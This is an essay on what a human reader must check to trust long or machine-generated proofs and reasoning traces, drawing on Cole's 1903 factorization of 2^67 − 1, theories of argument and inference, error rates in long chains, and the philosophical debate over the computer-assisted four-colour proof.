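# What a human must check to trust machine-generated proofs and reasoning traces

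## What makes a conclusion acceptable, and what lets a reader tell that it is?

A proof or an argument offers grounds for a conclusion, and those grounds can be good even if a given reader cannot tell that they are. When a machine has written the argument, readers often cannot tell whether its grounds are good, because it may run to millions of lines or take steps that no person can follow. The same problem arose long before such machines existed, in a case involving a single number.

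On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society on the number 2^67 − 1. The French scholar Marin Mersenne had claimed in the seventeenth century that this number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) retells the usual account of the meeting. Cole worked out the number on one side of the blackboard, crossed to the other side, multiplied two smaller numbers by hand, and sat down to a standing ovation without having spoken a word:

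193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2^67 − 1

So 2^67 − 1 is not prime, and Mersenne was wrong. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole told the mathematician E. T. Bell in 1911 that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Bell's story circulates in many versions, and shreevatsa, in *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903*, questions both the Sundays and the applause. A reader can check the arithmetic without knowing whether the story is true.

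The factors of 2^67 − 1 were the same in Mersenne's day as in 1903, but what readers could tell about them had changed. PrimePages' *193707721* records that Édouard Lucas, a French number theorist, showed in 1876 that the number is composite without finding a factor. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, called Lucas's method brilliant and noted that it gives no means of finding the factors. He also reported that Lucas had announced in *Théorie des nombres* that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are composite. Cole could only presume which method Lucas had used. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which R. E. Powers, an American amateur, found to be prime in 1911. Both claims appeared on the same page with the same support, so a reader who had only that page could not have told which was correct.

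### Two kinds of condition

For the grounds to support a conclusion, the premises must be true, or at least justified, and the steps must lead from them to the conclusion. These are acceptability conditions, and they can hold whether or not anyone can tell that they do. To tell that they hold, a reader needs access to the argument, enough understanding to follow it, time, suitable tools and a reliable check. Whether these recognition conditions are met depends on the particular reader and tools.

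These demands are modest for Cole's equation. The factors are on the page, and the reader needs only pencil and paper, an understanding of long multiplication, and time for about a hundred single-digit products. The reliability of the check is easier to overlook. One quick check is casting out nines, which compares remainders on division by nine. The digits of the two factors add up to 37 and 64, which each leave remainder 1, so the product must also leave remainder 1. The digits of the 21-digit number add up to 109, which leaves remainder 1 as required. The test takes a minute and catches many slips, but it never catches two swapped digits in the product. A reader who stopped there would believe a true equation because it passed a test that some false equations also pass.

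What a reader needs in order to recognise that the number is composite depends on the reader, although the number itself stays the same. A child who has not learnt long multiplication cannot use the factors to check it, while a specialist who can carry out Lucas's test does not need them.

The conditions for accepting a conclusion also depend on the claim. Multiplying out Cole's equation shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but it doesn't show that the two factors are prime, which Cole also believed. To confirm that the larger factor is prime, a reader would have to rule out every possible divisor up to its square root, about 873,000. Cole reported that he had sifted the first sixteen million numbers for factors and found none, and a sound search of that range would be more than enough. But he had strengthened his sieve with a presumption about certain remainders, and he printed the result without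 the working, so his readers had to repeat the work or take his word.

Whether the grounds support a conclusion and whether a reader thinks they do can combine in four ways. The columns below record the reader's judgment, which may be mistaken.

| | The reader accepts the argument | The reader does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The grounds support the conclusion | Cole's two factors, multiplied out: 2^67 − 1 is composite | A correct proof that nobody can check: too long for a lifetime's reading, with no program to go through it |
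| The grounds do not support the conclusion | A persuasive false proof: "a composite exponent *n* always makes 2^*n* − 1 composite, so a prime exponent makes it prime" | Paul Seelhoff's proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime, as Cole read it |

The false proof starts from the fact that composite exponents give composite numbers, but that implies nothing about prime exponents. The first few cases are encouraging, since the exponents 3, 5 and 7 give the primes 7, 31 and 127. However, the exponent 11 gives 2047, which is 23 × 89, and Cole's exponent is another counterexample. A reader who misses the gap in the proof may feel as sure as one who has multiplied out Cole's factors.

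Cole used the work of Seelhoff, a German schoolteacher, but called Seelhoff's proof "hardly satisfactory" and established the result again by his own computation. The result was true, so a failed argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. If a proof is correct but nobody can check it, a reader cannot distinguish it from an equally long proof that contains an error. The philosopher Paul Teller drew much the same distinction between a proof being correct and a reader being able to tell that it is when computers entered mathematics.

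### The argument as a checklist

Philosophers of argument arrived at the distinction through a dispute over what arguments are for. Rhetorical theorists say persuasion, and consensus theorists say agreement. On the epistemological theory of argument, the purpose is to bring someone to a justified belief. Christoph Lumer, in *The Epistemological Theory of Argument* (2005), set out what this requires of a deductive argument, one whose premises are meant to guarantee its conclusion. Slightly shortened, his conditions are:

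- The premises are true, and they logically imply the conclusion.
- At least one person has a justified belief in the premises and does not yet have one in the conclusion.
- The reader is attentive, open-minded and competent in the language, knows that the premises are true, and does not yet know that the conclusion is.
- The implication is direct enough for this reader to grasp it easily.

Lumer calls an argument argumentatively valid if it meets the first two conditions and makes clear which statement is the conclusion. The other two conditions make up situational adequacy, which is a relation between the argument and one reader at one time. He separates the two sets because acceptability "does not depend on subjects recognizing it", and a conclusion can be acceptable even if no one has access to the reasons for it.

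Lumer also explains how an argument leads a reader to believe its conclusion. Every good argument relies on a general principle about when a statement is true or acceptable. For deduction, the principle is that a statement is true if true premises logically imply it. The reader uses this principle as a checklist, checking that the argument's premises are true and that its conclusion follows from them. If the arguer has chosen well, readers can make each check immediately and so convince themselves of the conclusion.

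An arguer helps the reader mainly by choosing good premises. Infinitely many sets of true premises imply any given truth, but most are useless because nobody can know the premises are true without already knowing the conclusion. Cole spent his Sundays finding premises that anyone could check. Lumer uses the same point to answer the old complaint that deduction teaches nothing new because the premises already contain the conclusion. Every mathematician in 1902 accepted the rules of arithmetic, which imply that 2^67 − 1 is composite. But nobody can work out all the consequences of what they accept, and a good argument shows how to reach one of them.

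Lumer's terms do not exactly match the two kinds of condition. The argument "2^67 − 1 is composite, therefore 2^67 − 1 is composite" has a true premise that implies its conclusion, but nobody could learn anything from it, and Lumer's second condition excludes it. Lumer (2026) confirms in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument* that his notion of validity rules out circular arguments and overlarge steps. Only the first condition on his list is purely a matter of acceptability, since the second already involves some possible reader.

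Lumer counts a conclusion as acceptable if it is true, highly probable or close to the truth, and Cole's paper contains an argument for a highly probable conclusion. A quadratic remainder of a number N is a remainder left when a square is divided by N. Cole drew up a table of such remainders and tried to reduce them to single primes by removing common factors. If the reduction succeeds throughout, N is prime. If repeated attempts fail, he wrote, there is a strong presumption "amounting almost to certainty" that N is composite. Unlike a correct multiplication, which no later discovery can overturn, this presumption would be overturned by a single later success. Lumer accepts that even a good uncertain argument holds only relative to a body of evidence. For such arguments, acceptability is independent of the reader only after someone has settled which evidence counts.

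### Arguments and the people who use them

Members of the epistemological camp disagree about how far an argument's quality depends on anyone's beliefs. Biro and Siegel (2006), in *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation*, maintain that it does not depend on them. They point out that people sometimes persuade with bad arguments and fail to persuade with good ones, and that neither remark would make sense if a good argument were simply one that persuades. They also distinguish showing that someone has a reason to believe something from showing that person that he has it. A speaker may do the first without doing the second.

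Their test case comes from the philosopher David Sanford. All members of a club attended the University of Texas; Twardowski is a member; so Twardowski attended the University of Texas. Suppose the speaker knows the first premise only because he has asked every member, Twardowski included. Sanford says that he begs the question, since he relied on the conclusion to get the premise. But the club also has a bylaw restricting membership to people who attended Texas, and the speaker could have learnt the premise from that. Biro and Siegel reply that the speaker may well beg the question but the argument does not, because the premise can be learnt without relying on the conclusion, whether or not he learnt it that way. Sanford and his allies think that how he actually learnt it decides the matter. Both verdicts are useful here, provided we remember that Biro and Siegel are assessing an argument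 in its circumstances, while Sanford is assessing a person's use of it. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, allows for both by distinguishing an argument as an abstract structure, such as Euclid's proof that there is no highest prime, from the act of presenting it to somebody.

Huss (2005) objected that the epistemological approach has no advantage over the consensus approach for giving people advice they can use when they argue. The objection is fair against acceptability conditions alone, since "Start from true premises" is little help to someone who cannot tell which premises are true. This is a reason to spell out recognition conditions as well, but a poor reason to replace support with agreement, since Lucas's readers could all have agreed that 2^89 − 1 is composite even though it is prime.

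### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, has a related distinction between propositional and doxastic justification, which Roderick Firth introduced in 1978. In *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, Silva and Oliveira give the example of someone who knows that Simon said he would be home and that Simon is reliable. She has propositional justification for believing that Simon is home because good reasons are available to her, even if the thought never occurs to her. She has doxastic justification only if she forms the belief and bases it on those reasons in an appropriate way. If she believes it on a whim instead, she lacks doxastic justification, even though she has good reasons available.

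Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010) gives an example that shows why "in an appropriate way" matters. Two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. Mr Ponens uses the ordinary rule that takes one from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Mr Lacy uses a rule of his own, which allows any statement to be inferred from any two others. The conclusion does follow from their shared premises, but only Ponens is justified in believing it. A reader who accepts every line of every proof is, like Lacy, not justified in believing the conclusion, even when the proof is correct.

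Propositional justification differs from acceptability because it belongs to a particular person. Turri explains it by what that person is able to do with her reasons, and *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* (2023) also gives a person's cognitive limits a prominent role. There are therefore three situations to distinguish. Before Lucas, arithmetic supported the conclusion that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but nobody had justification for believing it. After Cole's multiplication, every mathematician in the room had that justification. A mathematician who ignored the blackboard and believed the result because 67 struck him as an unlucky number would have had the justification available but not based his belief on it.

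A colleague who believes a result because a careful mathematician reported it can have good reason to, even if he has checked no arithmetic, since such reports are seldom wrong. Lumer classes arguments from expert opinion as probabilistic arguments of this form. To judge such an argument, the colleague has to check the source's record. Likewise, anyone who accepts a proof because a computer program approved it has to check the program's record.

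### Terms for machine-made arguments

A prose proof is written in ordinary mathematical language for human readers, and its author leaves out what he expects them to supply. Just before giving his factors, Cole wrote that "a few further tests suffice to show that the goal is near", but he did not print the tests. How much a reader can recognise in such a proof depends heavily on training.

A formal proof is written in an exact logical language, with every step spelt out so that a machine can check it by fixed rules. People and machines write and check formal proofs in a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Time and understanding matter much less to someone who can run the check, but that person has to rely on the program and know what the formal statement means.

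A certificate is extra data that make a claim easy to check, however hard the data were to find. Cole's pair of factors is a certificate that 2^67 − 1 is composite. He said it took him years to find, but a patient reader can check it in an hour or so. The check doesn't depend on who found the factors or how, so a reader could accept them from a stranger or a machine.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes on the way to its answer. A reader can ask whether the steps support the answer, and also whether the trace reports what led the model there, which researchers call faithfulness. The question of faithfulness also arises for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal theories, on which a belief rests on a reason only if the reason caused the belief in an appropriate way. On these theories, a person can give an excellent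 reason that played no part in forming their belief, and a listener who checks only the reason will not notice.

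## Must a reader see why every step follows?

Turri's Mr Lacy had premises that implied his conclusion, and he still wasn't justified in believing it. A natural diagnosis is that he did not see why it followed. If so, anyone who wants to learn something from a proof has to see why each of its steps follows. The case for this demand runs:

1. An argument justifies a reader in believing its conclusion only if the reader infers the conclusion from the premises.
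2. To infer one statement from others, a person must recognise that they support it. Otherwise the earlier beliefs merely cause the later one, as a smell may bring back a memory.
3. A long argument is a chain of steps, and the reader's justification for the last line depends on every link.
4. So the reader must recognise, at every step, that the earlier lines support the next.

If this is right, no formal proof of a million lines can by itself justify anyone in believing its theorem, because nobody could go through it in this way. Philosophers have mostly disputed the claim that inferring requires recognising support. The claim about chains also causes problems when arguments are long, although it looks harmless.

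### Carroll's regress

In 1895 the journal *Mind* printed a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, it drew no replies in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, borrows a small piece of reasoning from Euclid, which in slightly different words is:

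- A: Two things that equal a third thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. He says he has not yet granted C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant it, and the Tortoise does so as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. The Tortoise can then raise the same doubt about the three premises, because Z follows from them only if D holds, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants D as well, then questions the four premises in the same way. When the narrator passes by some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

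Achilles has enough premises, since every statement he adds is true and the Tortoise readily grants each one. But he never infers Z from them. Instead he adds "Z follows from A and B" as another premise, and Z then has to follow from the larger set. Lumer's checklist would lead to the same regress if readers had to add the result of each check as a premise and then check the enlarged argument.

Logicians avoid the regress by keeping rules separate from premises. A formal system without rules proves only its axioms, however many it has. If it has a rule that allows Z to be written once A, B and C are there, the proof ends at the next line. The kernel of a proof assistant has such rules built into its code rather than reading them from the premises.

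But a person can apply a rule blindly, and Mr Lacy also had a rule. Carroll's dialogue is good evidence that recognising that a step follows cannot mean accepting a further premise. Readers may still have to do so in some other way.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. This inference takes little effort, but it is still something he does, unlike noticing that one object is further away than another. Boghossian holds that in any such inference, the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition, and it offers a way to distinguish inference from one belief merely causing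 another.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, say that this "taking" is most naturally understood as a belief that the premises support the conclusion, and they find several problems with this view. One is that the condition demands too much of simple reasoners. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She has worked out that her father is home, but she presumably has no concept of evidence or entailment.

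The belief that the premises support the conclusion also needs its own justification. A detective may believe that the fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. He probably inferred this from a general principle about fingerprints. Under the taking condition, that inference also requires a belief that its premises support its conclusion, and so on. Even if he could stop this regress, the belief would have to help him reach his conclusion. If it helps as an extra premise, Carroll's regress begins again.

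Boghossian has since suggested that taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that the premises support the conclusion. Intuitions can arguably justify beliefs without needing justification themselves, so the chain of justifications could end there. But someone who believes P and has the intuition that P supports Q still has to conclude Q, and that looks like another inference.

Smithies reports that Boghossian answers with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. Boghossian says the intention guides the player's stroke without any inference. Smithies replies that the player prepares a backhand only because he believes the ball is coming to his left. On Smithies's view, the player does make an inference, combining "if it comes to my left, I'll hit a backhand" with "it is coming to my left", though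 too fast to think it through consciously.

Wright (2012) concluded that philosophers should drop the condition. They would then need another way to explain an oddity that Ulf Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) describes as a relative of Moore's paradox ("it is raining, but I don't believe it"). It would be absurd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes tell you nothing about tests. If inferring involves believing that the premises support the conclusion, this is absurd because your beliefs contradict each other. McHugh and Way answer that a weaker condition also explains the absurdity: a person who infers must not believe that the premises fail to support the conclusion. The toddler meets this condition without having any concept of support.

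The critics have the better case about inference in general, but someone checking a proof is not in the toddler's position. Smithies distinguishes ordinary inference from what the philosopher Tyler Burge calls critical reasoning, in which people explicitly consider whether premises support a conclusion. McHugh and Way also allow for a reflective kind of inference that requires taking. Checking a proof is critical reasoning. A reader who merely has no doubts about a step satisfies the weaker condition but has not checked the step. So a person who vouches for a step has to judge whether it follows, but other people who rely on the proof may not have to.

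### Following a reliable rule

Externalists about justification hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer cannot discover by reflection. On this view, an inference is justified if the person follows a rule that reliably leads from truths to truths. The toddler meets this standard, and so does a pupil who multiplies correctly without knowing why the method works. Many of the people who have checked Cole's factors probably didn't know why it works either. Externalists can also answer the Tortoise briefly, since following a rule is something a person does and needs no entry in the notebook.

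However, a reliable rule isn't enough. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians ordinarily accept, so a rule of inferring it directly from those axioms would never lead from truth to falsehood. Someone who adopted that rule in 1700 because he liked the theorem would have had a reliable rule but no justification. The externalist can reply that how he acquired the rule matters too. People who adopt rules because they like the results usually end up with bad ones, whereas a pupil with a competent teacher usually ends up with good ones. With this addition, the externalist can also say that a person who relies on a proof checker is justified, provided that the checker is reliable and the person chose it in a way that would probably have exposed a bad one.

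This makes proof less special than mathematicians take it to be. They are fallible, so their proofs have an error rate, which may be no lower than that of methods that prove nothing. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls this the reliability argument. For example, the Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime by using randomly chosen numbers. An odd composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion. Few readers of long proofs are that reliable. Yet mathematicians accept only proof as justification, which suggests that they want something from it besides a low error rate.

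### How a valid inference gives a ground

The logician Dag Prawitz has tried to say what else a proof provides. As the philosopher Olav Gjelsvik puts it, Prawitz asks why some inferences confer evidence on their conclusions when we already have evidence for the premises. The usual definition of validity, on which the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, does not answer this question. If a step only had to be valid in that sense, the man in 1700 would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Prawitz (2024) points out in *The Validity of Inference and Argument* that no proof would then need more than one step.

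Prawitz calls steps that preserve truth sound, and he requires more of a valid step. Given any grounds for the premises, it must be directly apparent from the meanings of the sentences, without further inference, that there is a ground for the conclusion. The step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" is valid because, on this view of meaning, a proof of "A and B" is a proof of "A" put together with a proof of "B". The step from "two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube" to a contradiction is sound, since no such cubes exist, but it is not valid. The meanings of the words do not make the contradiction apparent, so a proof has to reach it through a long chain of valid steps.

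This account is circular, as Prawitz acknowledges and as the logician Per Martin-Löf had noted in lectures. In mathematics the ground for an assertion is a proof, a proof is a chain of valid inferences, and a valid inference is one that provides a ground. Prawitz has tried several ways to avoid the circle, and his working hypothesis is now that ground and valid inference can't be defined without each other. He also concedes that "appears directly" is vague. Even so, his account identifies what the man in 1700 lacked, which the externalist could explain only by looking into the man's past.

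### Proofs that nobody could recognise

If a step is valid only when the reason for it becomes apparent, it is harder to separate what makes the step acceptable from what it takes to recognise it as acceptable. Constructivists, who hold that mathematical truth depends on what can be proved, have raised this objection. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that understanding a mathematical statement means being able to recognise a proof of it. On his view, a proof that nobody could ever recognise is not a proof. Martin-Löf similarly regards a proof as what makes a judgment evident.

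Prawitz supports them with an argument about "if A then B". Many constructivists say that a proof of this statement is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose somebody writes down a method that works, but nobody has any reason to think it does. Prawitz denies that the method alone justifies asserting "if A then B", because its author also needs grounds for believing that it works.

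This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that support doesn't depend on whether anyone could recognise it. But a proof can be recognisable in principle even if a given reader can't recognise it. Prawitz rejects the idea that an inference could be valid for one person and not for another. He requires only that the ground could in principle become known, which makes the conclusion potentially evident. A proof that would take a thousand lifetimes to read can meet this requirement, since every step is recognisable and readers lack only the time. It still gives no living reader a reason to believe its conclusion. A constructivist can therefore agree that a correct proof may be too long for anyone to check, and can ask separately what a particular reader can recognise.

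A stricter constructivist might count only proofs that people can actually get through. It is then hard to set a maximum length for a proof. If someone can get through a proof of a given length, one more step will hardly stop her from finishing, but enough extra steps certainly will.

### Long chains and fallible readers

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes held that we grasp a simple inference in a single act, which he called intuition. To infer that 2 and 2 make the same as 3 and 1, a person must see that each pair makes 4 and that the conclusion follows from those two facts. Nobody can take in a long deduction this way. Descartes compared it to a chain. We know that the last link connects with the first because we have gone along the links and remember that each joined the next, so our certainty depends partly on memory.

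Descartes offers a remedy in Rules VII and XI. Someone who has learnt one at a time how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not yet see how A relates to E. Descartes tells him to run through the relations repeatedly until he can pass from the first to the last so quickly that he leaves almost nothing to memory. This may well work for five magnitudes, but no amount of practice would make it work for a proof of a million lines.

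Descartes saw that some lists would take more than a lifetime to examine item by item, so he recommended sorting the items into classes and examining those instead. Mathematicians used a reduction of this kind when they proved the four-colour theorem with a computer's help in 1976. Descartes allowed no errors, because "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain".

Descartes thought the danger lay in skipping a link, because he believed people could not get a simple deduction wrong. Hume disagreed in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He grants that the rules of mathematics are certain but says that our faculties often depart from them, so a mathematician must consider his own record of mistakes as well as the proof. Merchants do something similar when they trust the way their accounts are constructed more than the accountant's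 skill.

Hume then argues that even short calculations are only probable. Nobody, he says, claims more than probability for a long addition. We can shorten it little by little until only two single numbers remain, without finding a point where probability becomes certainty. And if each small addition were certain, the total would be certain too, which it is not. Descartes could answer that each addition is certain while we are doing it and that only our memory of it is doubtful. That helps little in practice, because a reader who finishes a long proof has only a memory of most of it.

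Hume's next argument is much worse. He adds a doubt about his estimate of his own reliability, then a doubt about that doubt, and so on, and claims that endless reductions must bring any belief down to nothing. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called this "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Endless reductions need not bring a quantity to zero. Taking away 1% of it, then 0.01% of what remains, then 0.0001%, and so on, leaves nearly 99%. Reconsidering one's reliability can also raise confidence. Hume himself says that nobody has ever sincerely and constantly held the sceptical conclusion.

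### The chance of a slip in a thousand steps

The worry about length does not need Hume's endless doubts. Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps and that a reader judges each one correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance of getting through without a slip is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a reader makes an average of one slip per thousand steps, the chance of checking 10,000 steps without a slip is less than one in 20,000. For a 99% chance of getting through a million steps, the reader could make only about one slip per hundred million steps. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, does a similar calculation with a 1% chance of error per step. The chance of making no errors is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 2% after 400. He finds this puzzling because even a simple result in number theory can take thousands of formal steps, yet mathematicians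 plainly can tell that many proofs are correct.

Part of the explanation is that 37% is the chance that the reader makes no slip of any kind, including rejecting a good step, rather than the chance that a proof she accepts is correct. Suppose that half the proofs she receives are correct, the other half contain exactly one bad step, and she accepts a proof only if every step looks right to her. She accepts a correct proof about 37% of the time. To accept a flawed one, she must miss the bad step and make no other slip, which happens about 0.037% of the time. So 999 out of every 1,000 proofs she accepts are correct, and most of her slips make her reject good proofs, which she can read again. In practice she will do somewhat worse, because bad steps that survive in a finished proof tend to look right. For someone adding a long column of numbers, however, 37% is the relevant figure, since nearly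 any slip makes the total wrong.

Avigad's own explanation is that ordinary proofs are less fragile than chains. Mathematicians divide them into lemmas, and they can often repair a faulty lemma without changing the rest of the proof. They also state lemmas as generally as they can, which makes it easier to find a counterexample to a false one. Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein showed a computer's negative answer to a sum with no negative terms. Borwein thought it was an advantage that the mistake was so obvious, because nobody would have believed the answer.

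There is often also more than one way to reach a result. If three independent routes each have a 25% chance of failing, all three will fail only one time in 64. Rereading a proof helps for the same reason, as does showing it to friends, which Hume says raises a mathematician's confidence still more. If two people independently read all 1,000 steps, the chance that they both slip at the same step is about 0.1%, compared with a 63% chance that a single reader slips somewhere. But people who learnt from the same books tend to miss the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests, though still considerable.

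The calculation fits a program that checks formal proofs even less well, because the program runs the same code at every step, so its errors share a cause. Apart from hardware faults, correct code for a rule will apply it correctly every time, while a bug in that code will cause the same mistake whenever the same situation arises.

Suppose the program checking a proof has a 1% chance of containing a bug that could make it accept a bad step. A longer proof has more opportunities to trigger the bug, but the chance that the bug causes a wrong verdict never exceeds 1%, so it would be wrong to multiply 0.99 by itself for every line. Running the program again guards against a temporary hardware fault but not against the bug, which will produce the same verdict on the same proof. People need a different check to catch the bug, such as a second program written independently by someone else.

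## Can a proof that no one can read through give knowledge?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. The problem had been open for more than a century. Nobody could check the proof by reading it, because it relied on computer calculations too long to repeat by hand. Philosophers began to ask whether mathematicians who accepted the proof really knew the theorem was true and, if so, how.

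### What the computer did

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction, supposing that some map needs five colours and choosing one with as few countries as possible. They listed configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring countries, and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each configuration is reducible, meaning that no such map can contain it. So no map needs five colours.

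A country with exactly three neighbours is a simple reducible configuration. If we merge it with one of its neighbours, the map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough. When we restore the country, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the map did not need five colours after all.

Larger configurations take far more work. A ring of twelve countries around a configuration can be coloured in 22,144 ways, even when colourings that differ only by swapping colour names are counted as one. The most direct test checks, for each colouring, whether it extends to the countries inside the ring, or whether swapping two colours along a chain of countries outside turns it into a colouring that does.

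Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879 that had only four cases. Mathematicians could read all of it, yet they believed it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Appel and Haken's proof needed far more cases. Paulson (2023) says in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that their program checked 1,936 configurations, while Duede and Davey give the number as 1,834 in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Duede and Davey also say the program checked whether four colours suffice for each configuration. The proof needed the stronger result that each configuration is reducible. The calculations took more than a month of computer time.

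People also checked about ten thousand cases by hand to show that the list was complete, and Paulson notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. People worried about errors in the program, but nobody seemed bothered about errors in the work done by hand. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection of an early talk about the proof, where listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

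### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that the proof had changed mathematics. His 1979 paper, "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", argued roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians have always expected proofs to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable. A proof is surveyable if a person can go through it and check it as a whole, and formalisable if someone could turn it into a formal proof.
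2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's work by hand would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept the proof because they trust the computer, and their trust rests on experience of computers.
4. So anyone who calls it a proof has changed what "proof" means, and anyone who knows the theorem knows it partly through experience.

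Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and a posteriori if it does. Tymoczko held that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew a posteriori. As Duede and Davey reconstruct his view, this knowledge depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. We would have to learn that by testing programs, much as we test a thermometer to learn whether it is reliable.

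Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely. Sometimes he means taking in a proof at a glance, sometimes checking it step by step, and sometimes doing the calculations by hand. Many long proofs that nobody disputes can't be taken in at a glance, so his argument works best if surveying means checking step by step. Even then, the argument has two conclusions, one about the word "proof" and one about how people know the theorem, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

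### Teller's reply

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. On his view, surveyability lets us assure ourselves that we have a proof, but it is not part of what makes something a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, it produces a proof in the old sense. We may worry that the program made an error, but that is a worry about whether the proof is correct, and it gives us no reason to think that a correct one would be a proof only in some new sense.

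Teller compares the computer with a good mathematician whose proof is too complex for Teller to follow. That he cannot follow it does not make it a different kind of proof, and he sees no reason why this should change if nobody else can follow it either.

This is a good answer to the charge about the word "proof". Surveyability helps people recognize a proof but doesn't make an argument one, since Kempe's argument was easy to survey and still wasn't a proof. But mathematicians also need a reason to think that the proof is correct, and here their reason is that the program ran and reported success. If they can judge only from experience whether to believe that report, their knowledge is empirical, however ordinary the proof may be. So Teller has not answered Tymoczko's other charge, that the theorem is known empirically.

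Teller's comparison also leaves out the colleague's own knowledge. When he can't follow a colleague's proof, she still can. She knows the theorem because she has worked through the argument, and he can take her word for it. No one had worked through the whole four-colour proof, so no one could vouch for the theorem in the same way.

Dag Prawitz, who holds that a valid inference must do more than preserve truth, later accepted only part of Tymoczko's conclusion. Secco and Pereira report that he considers the theorem known only a posteriori, because the proof relies on computers. But he also thinks that a report of a proof can deserve more trust when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a person. If he is right, we can know a theorem partly through experience without being less certain of it.

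### Does ordinary calculation rest on experience?

In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that using a computer made the proof depend on experience, but denied that this was new. They thought that anyone who relies on a calculation must believe that it contains no mistakes and that the result in front of her is the one she obtained. Both beliefs need support from experience.

Anyone who multiplies out Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 is in this position. When she reaches the answer, she relies on digits she wrote down earlier and on her track record of writing them correctly. If this makes her knowledge empirical, mathematicians had empirical knowledge long before the four-colour theorem was proved in 1976, and Tymoczko was wrong to call that theorem the first case of it.

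Descartes's distinction between a single act of intuition and a long deduction partly answers Detlefsen and Luker's point, which is strongest for long calculations. But much of ordinary mathematics involves such calculations. So someone who holds that mathematical knowledge is a priori must either restrict the claim to what a person can take in at once or argue that relying on memory and written notes does not make knowledge empirical.

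### Wittgenstein on surveyability

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that surveyability mattered to the concept of proof. He wrote in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that "only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'" (quoted by Secco and Pereira). He also held that we must be able to decide with certainty whether we have the same proof twice.

Büttner (2017), in *Surveyability and mathematical certainty*, takes this to mean that we can call a pattern of signs a "proof" only if we can come to agree, just by looking, whether it has the right structure. If that is correct, Teller was wrong to treat surveyability as merely a means of checking. Stuart Shanker, who followed Wittgenstein, concluded in 1987 that Appel and Haken had solved the problem only empirically and had not proved a theorem.

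Büttner thinks the condition doesn't describe how people actually use the word, and he seems to be right, since mathematicians generally say that Appel and Haken proved the theorem. But he thinks Wittgenstein can give up this condition and still hold that a proof is not an experiment. Secco and Pereira use Shelley Stillwell's work to explain the difference. Scientists who repeat an experiment may get a different result without having made a mistake, but if two people do the same calculation and get different results, at least one of them has made a mistake.

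The four-colour program was doing a calculation in this sense, not conducting an experiment on maps. If two runs had disagreed about whether a configuration was reducible, everyone would have concluded that a run was faulty, and someone would have had to examine the program and the machine to find out which. So trust in a particular run may still depend on experience of the machine.

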